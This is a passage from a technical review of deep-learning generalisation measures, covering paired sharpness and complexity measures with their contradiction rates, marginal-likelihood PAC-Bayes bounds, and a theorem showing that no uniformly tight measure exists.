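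The range of widths has to include networks that can barely fit the training data, where extra width reduces the generalisation gap most. Such networks may not reach the target loss of 0.01, and both large experiments discarded runs that missed it. Keeping this rule would remove many of the comparisons that the wider range was meant to add. A higher target loss for every network would keep them but would leave some training errors, so the analysis would have to use the gap and not just the test error.

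More test images would help too. Under the formula of Dziugaite and colleagues, keeping pairs that differ by $\Delta$ takes about $3.84/\Delta^2$ test images, which is 9,600 for two percentage points, 38,400 for one and about 154,000 for half a point. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images. An easier solution is to base the filter on the actual variation. It would compare the average gaps of the ten seeds at each width on the same test images, and drop a comparison only if the averages are too close to order.

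The critical learning rate may depend on width, so changing width at a fixed learning rate could affect the measures in two ways. Running every width at several learning rates would separate these effects.

Finally, the experimenter should compute each measure before and after training. If the product of Frobenius norms grows with width by the same factor at both points, that growth comes from the starting weights. These records can distinguish the two views. If Dziugaite and colleagues are right, the measures will rank networks correctly at the narrow end, where the gap changes by several points, and fail only on the plateau. If the measures respond wrongly to width, they will rise with width at the narrow end while the gap falls.

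## Whether a better measure can follow every change

Each measure in the two large experiments reduces a trained network to one number, and none of them followed every change. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026), Ziyu Cheng and three colleagues suggest that this reduction may be part of the problem, and they describe each network by its sharpness and its complexity separately. Other researchers have tried measures that don't use the trained weights, and there is also a proof that limits what any measure can do.

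### Sharpness and norm as separate numbers

The idea of using both goes back to the 2017 paper by Neyshabur and colleagues, who argued that sharpness cannot ensure good generalisation without a norm beside it. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, state the bound behind that argument. Add random noise $\nu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the noisy network's average loss on unseen data exceeds the original network's training loss by at most

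$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[\hat L(w+\nu)\big]-\hat L(w)}_{\text{expected sharpness}}\;+\;4\sqrt{\frac1m\left(\frac{\|w\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}\right)} .$$

Suppose the squared weights sum to 100, there are 50,000 training images and $\delta$ is 0.01. With $\sigma=0.1$ the second term is 1.27, and with $\sigma=0.2$ it is 0.64. But more noise also raises the training loss, so the first term grows.

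Neyshabur and colleagues plotted sharpness against the norm term. Together, the two explained differences between networks trained on true and random labels that sharpness alone had not. According to Valle-Pérez and Louis, the bound also followed changes in the number of training examples but not in the degree of over-parameterisation.

Jiang and colleagues described that study as small and limited to correlations. In their own experiment, they tested measures that merge sharpness and norm by a fixed formula. The PAC-Bayes measure had an overall granulated score of 0.360 and the sharpness bound 0.398, so they ranked about 68% and 70% of pairs correctly. Removing the norm changed little. Cheng and colleagues point out that this could be because sharpness and complexity do not explain generalisation, or because the formula that merges them loses information.

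### The contradiction rate

To separate these possibilities, Cheng and colleagues make a prediction only when one network has both lower sharpness and lower complexity than another. They predict that this network will have the smaller generalisation gap. The contradiction rate is the share of such comparisons in which it has the larger gap instead. Here are four invented networks, with the gap measured as test loss minus training loss, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

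| Network | Sharpness | Complexity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 0.5 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 0.3 |
| D | 6 | 8 | 0.4 |

Network A is lower than B, C and D on both numbers, and B and C are each lower than D on both, which gives five comparisons. Four match the prediction. The fifth contradicts it because B has a larger gap than D, so the contradiction rate is 1/5, or 20%.

Comparing B with C gives no prediction, because B is flatter but more complex. A measure that combines the two numbers has to rank them, and the ranking depends on the formula. Adding the numbers gives 9 for B and 8 for C, while multiplying them gives 14 for B and 15 for C.

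Leaving out pairs on which sharpness and complexity disagree lowers the contradiction rate even if neither measure becomes more accurate. Suppose each puts 25% of pairs in the wrong order, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 62.5% of pairs and are both wrong on 6.25%, so the contradiction rate among the pairs they agree on is 10%. A low rate is therefore impressive only when it is lower than this effect would produce.

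### What sixteen pairs achieved

Cheng and colleagues trained 48 to 60 networks for each of 12 combinations of architecture, optimiser and data set (CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100). Within each combination, they varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum. They kept only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01.

They combined four sharpness measures with four complexity measures. Two of the sharpness measures use the curvature of the loss at the solution: one sums it over all directions, and the other takes the steepest direction. The other two measure how much the loss rises when the weights are disturbed substantially. In the summed version, each weight receives random noise with a standard deviation of half the weight's size. All four scale the disturbance to the weights.

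The complexity measures were the Frobenius norm of the whole network, the path norm, the product of spectral norms and a "function norm" computed only from the network's outputs:

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\big(f_k(x_i)-\bar f(x_i)\big)^2}\, ,$$

where $f_k(x_i)$ is the score for class $k$ on image $x_i$ from a fixed reference set, and $\bar f(x_i)$ is the average score on that image. Subtracting the average makes sense because adding the same number to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The small network worked through at the start gives scores of 6 and 3 for the input (1, 1). Their average is 4.5, the differences are 1.5 and −1.5, and this input contributes 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5 to the sum.

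The table gives contradiction rates for the summed sharpness measures, paired with the function norm or the Frobenius norm.

| Networks | Large disturbance, function norm | Large disturbance, Frobenius norm | Curvature at the solution, function norm | Curvature at the solution, Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 1.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| ResNet-18 without normalisation, SGD | 1.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 49.5% |
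| VGG-13 without normalisation, SGD | 3.4% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 61.0% |
| ResNet-18, AdamW | 3.6% | 10.1% | 44.1% | 28.9% |
| Vision transformer, AdamW | 9.4% | 7.0% | 40.6% | 39.8% |
| Four CIFAR-10 architectures pooled, SGD | 2.1% | 29.9% | 4.1% | 65.6% |
| WideResNet without normalisation, SGD | 31.3% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 51.0% |

AdamW is a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step.

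The size of the disturbance mattered much more than how the curvature was summarised. For VGG-13 without normalisation, paired with the Frobenius norm, the summed and steepest-direction curvatures had rates of 61.0% and 59.0% at the solution, which fell to 3.0% and 5.6% with the large disturbance. Used alone, curvature at the solution did worse than guessing in all four CIFAR-10 settings with SGD, possibly because under cross-entropy it mostly reflects how confident the network has become, while a large disturbance can change the network's predictions. The sharpness measures that did well on learning rate in Jiang and colleagues' experiment also used disturbances large enough to cause training errors.

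A large disturbance didn't help in every case. For a vision transformer without normalisation, paired with the Frobenius norm, it raised the rate from 24.5% to 39.5%.

The function norm was steadier than the Frobenius norm, especially when Cheng and colleagues pooled different architectures. Two networks that compute the same function have the same function norm, even if their weights differ. Frobenius norms also depend on how many weights an architecture has and how it spreads the computation across them, so they are hard to compare across architectures. Within a single setting trained with SGD and weight decay, the Frobenius norm often did about as well as the function norm. Cheng and colleagues suggest that weight decay keeps the layers balanced, which limits the rescaling problem.

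The low rates are only partly a result of leaving out the hard comparisons. For ResNet-18 with SGD, sharpness under the large disturbance misordered 13.3% of pairs when used alone, and the function norm misordered 25.7%. If their mistakes were independent, the two measures together would have a contradiction rate of about 5%, but the actual rate was 1.5%. The measures also did better together in a linear regression, which uses every network. Sharpness alone accounted for 86% of the variation in the gap, the function norm alone for 20% and the two together for 95%. However, the regression's weights were fitted to these gaps, so it describes these networks and may not predict others.

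The pairs of measures failed on a WideResNet (a residual network with extra filters) trained on CIFAR-100 without normalisation. The best of the 16 pairs had a contradiction rate of 27.7%, hardly better than the 29.1% of the function norm alone. Pairing the function norm with sharpness under a large disturbance would give a rate of about 26% if the two measures made independent mistakes, but the actual rate was 31.3%. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether these networks need better versions of the two measures or some further factor.

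Measuring the gap in loss may favour the function norm, which measures the size of the scores, because larger scores increase the loss on confident mistakes. The training losses also varied below the limit of 0.01, so the function norm may have succeeded partly because it reflected how far training had gone.

The sweeps can't show how the pair responds to learning rate alone, because three other hyperparameters varied with it. Under the trade-off that Matveev and colleagues describe, a higher learning rate lowers the sharpness and raises the Frobenius norm. Two networks that differ in this way are like B and C in the example, so the pair makes no prediction about them. The function norm might behave differently, but testing that would need a sweep of the learning rate alone. Cheng and colleagues also did not vary width or training set size.

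Some theory supports requiring both the norm and the sharpness to be lower. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) built a small transformer by hand that computes a given function of a string of zeros and ones. They then proved a guarantee for any network that fits the training data and whose norm and sharpness are no higher than the hand-built network's. They state this condition as an assumption, because a training method that minimises a weighted sum of the two could reduce one by raising the other. In their experiments, both were about 100 times lower in the trained networks than in the hand-built one.

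### The chance that random weights fit the data

If norms fail because they depend on weights instead of functions, a measure could be based on functions directly. Valle-Pérez and Louis consider the probability, $P(S)$, that an untrained network with random weights labels every example in the training set $S$ correctly. This is the marginal likelihood of $S$. It is extremely small, but it is much larger for labels that follow a simple rule than for random ones, because random weights tend to produce simple functions.

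To see why $P(S)$ bears on generalisation, imagine drawing many random networks and keeping only those that fit all $m$ training examples. A network with an error of $\epsilon$ on unseen data fits them with probability $(1-\epsilon)^m$. On average over training sets, networks with an error of $\epsilon$ or more therefore contribute at most $(1-\epsilon)^m$ to $P(S)$. If $P(S)$ is far larger than that, nearly all the networks that fit must have an error below $\epsilon$.

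The theorem makes this exact for problems with two classes in which some function the network can compute labels everything correctly. With probability at least $1-\delta_1$ over the training set, and at least $1-\delta_2$ over the choice among the networks that fit it,

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon)\;<\;\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)}+\ln m+\ln\frac1{\delta_1}+\ln\frac1{\delta_2}}{m-1} .$$

With 10,000 examples and both failure probabilities set to 0.01, the bound on the error is 9.7% if $P(S)=e^{-1000}$. If the labels are random and every labelling is equally likely, $P(S)=2^{-10{,}000}$ and the bound is 50.1%, about the error rate of guessing, which is correct for random labels.

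The calculation counts all the weight settings that fit the data, so it doesn't matter that many of them compute the same function. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that a PAC-Bayes bound over functions is never looser than the corresponding bound over weights. To calculate $P(S)$, they use the fact that the scores of a random network approach a normal distribution as its layers get wider. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the training set size, which limits the method to roughly 100,000 examples.

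Researchers compared one generalisation bound with the test errors of 19 architectures on five image data sets, each reduced to two classes. The bound rose as they randomised more labels, and with enough training images it usually ranked the data sets correctly by difficulty. As the training set grew, it fell at about the same rate as the test error. It also correctly predicted that average pooling (summarising neighbouring outputs by their mean) would do better than taking their maximum, and that either would do better than no pooling.

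But the learning rate does not appear in the formula, so the bound has the same value for networks trained at 0.001 and 0.1 and can't predict which has the smaller generalisation gap. Insensitivity to the learning rate partly explains both the bound's stability when the optimiser changes and the parameter count's perfect spread score. Zhang and Louis call the bound's insensitivity both a strength and a limitation. Measures of the trained weights, however, can change with the learning rate. Valle-Pérez and Louis say that one of them, the path norm, often did well when the learning rate changed in the experiment by Dziugaite and colleagues. This supports the inference that the disputed claim about norms includes the path norm.

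They defend the bound by arguing that it addresses only why networks generalise at all, which is a separate question from how tuning improves a network that already generalises. The theorem covers only networks drawn at random from those that fit the training data, so they rely on evidence from Mingard and colleagues (2020) that stochastic gradient descent finds functions with probabilities close to those of random sampling. However, the matrix model of Alexander and colleagues shows that such random draws and gradient descent are not always interchangeable.

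Width is missing for a different reason. The theorem applies to networks of any width, but the calculation treats every layer as infinitely wide, so 192 and 768 filters give the same value. This constant prediction is about right on the plateau but would be wrong for networks that can barely fit the data. Valle-Pérez and Louis suggest that corrections for finite width might fix this.

Researchers also disagree about how closely marginal likelihood is linked to generalisation. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) accepts that higher marginal likelihood can give a stronger formal guarantee, but argues that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks have only a limited connection to marginal likelihood or to generalisation. Zhang and Louis answer a related objection, that the infinite-width calculation ignores data augmentation and how trained networks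 learn new features. They use the bound to calibrate other measures and do not treat it as definitive.

A tight bound can also be a poor guide to why networks generalise. Zhang and Louis examined bounds that Lotfi and colleagues published in 2022, which are computed by compressing a network and are among the tightest available. As the training set grew, the complexity term stayed almost flat. Most of the bound came from the compressed network's training errors, which rose until they roughly matched its test errors. The bound was close to the true error mainly because compression had made the network worse.

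### A proof that no measure can suit every case

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) call a measure uniformly tight if it comes close to the true error for every training method and every kind of data. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, they proved that no such measure exists for over-parameterised networks if it depends only on the training set, the trained network and the class of functions the network belongs to.

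Suppose a network can give 100 images any combination of two labels, and it trains on 50 of them until it fits them perfectly. If the labels are arbitrary, the training set gives no information about the other 50. The network might label all of those correctly, in which case its error over the 100 images is zero. Under a typical alternative labelling that agrees with the same training set, it gets about 25 of the other 50 wrong, and its error is about 25%. A measure computed from the network and the training set must have the same value in both cases. The safest estimate of the error is 12.5%, which is off by about 12.5 percentage points in each case.

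In general, let $d$ be the VC dimension of the class and $n$ the number of training examples. The estimate is then off by at least about

$$\frac{d-n}{4d},$$

which is 1/8 when $n=d/2$ and approaches 1/4 as $d$ grows. The failure isn't confined to one contrived case. Any estimator misses by this much on about half of the combinations of data and training method in a large family, or else on simple methods that happen to output the correct function.

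The theorem assumes that some function in the class labels everything correctly, and that the labels could be any combination the class can produce. It defines a setting as over-parameterised if no method can learn all of these possible labellings from $n$ examples. The images can be ordinary photographs. The problem is impossible because nothing ties the labels to the images, unlike in real data sets.

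Gastpar and colleagues think the result covers most published norm, sharpness and PAC-Bayes bounds, but they acknowledge that others may disagree. The theorem limits how close an estimate can be. It doesn't directly address rankings, but the same reasoning applies to them. If two different networks both fit the training set, which one is better depends on how the unseen images are labelled. No measure computed only from the networks and the training set can rank them correctly under every labelling. On CIFAR-10 the labels are fixed, so a measure could still rank every pair of networks correctly there.

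Giving the measure information about how the network was trained removes only some of the difficulty. Gastpar and colleagues proved that, even with this information, no estimator can be accurate on every kind of data for a method that learns one suitable group of functions well. In one of their examples, a task with 11 labels, any two candidate functions agree on only 1/11 of the inputs, so the trained network's error is either 0 or about 91%. For methods that favour a subset of these functions, even an estimator with a full description of the method comes within 45 percentage points of the error at most 60% of the time. Choosing between the two possible errors by coin flip would do so 50% of the time.

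A measure could still work for a particular training method on a particular kind of data. Gastpar and colleagues say that sharpness, for example, might work for stochastic gradient descent from random starting weights. They recommend stating which data or which methods a proposed bound is for. Dziugaite and colleagues similarly fix the environments in advance. The marginal-likelihood bound also depends on such a restriction in practice, since it is small only when random networks produce the observed labels fairly often.

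### Predictions for the three changes

| | Training set size | Learning rate | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness and complexity as a pair | Not tested by Cheng and colleagues; the merged version of 2017 followed it | Varied only together with other settings; no prediction if sharpness falls and complexity rises | Not tested by Cheng and colleagues; the merged version of 2017 failed |
| Marginal-likelihood bound | Falls at about the same rate as the test error | No change | No change, because the calculation assumes infinite width |
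| Theorem of Gastpar and colleagues | The unavoidable error shrinks as $n$ approaches $d$ | No prediction | The unavoidable error grows if width raises $d$ |

The entries for the theorem concern how far an estimate can be from the truth, so they don't predict the gap. Sharpness and norms respond to training but can change in the opposite direction to the gap, while the marginal-likelihood bound changes with the data but doesn't depend on training. Li and Xu's pointwise measure changed least over their seven widths, but it has so far been tested only on that range, where the gap was flat.

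Valle-Pérez and Louis suggest combining their bound, which would account for the data and architecture, with a measure of flatness, which would account for the optimiser. The results of Cheng and colleagues suggest measuring flatness with a large disturbance and keeping the two numbers separate. Sweeping the learning rate alone would be a simple first test. The marginal likelihood would stay constant, so only the flatness measure could rank the networks.
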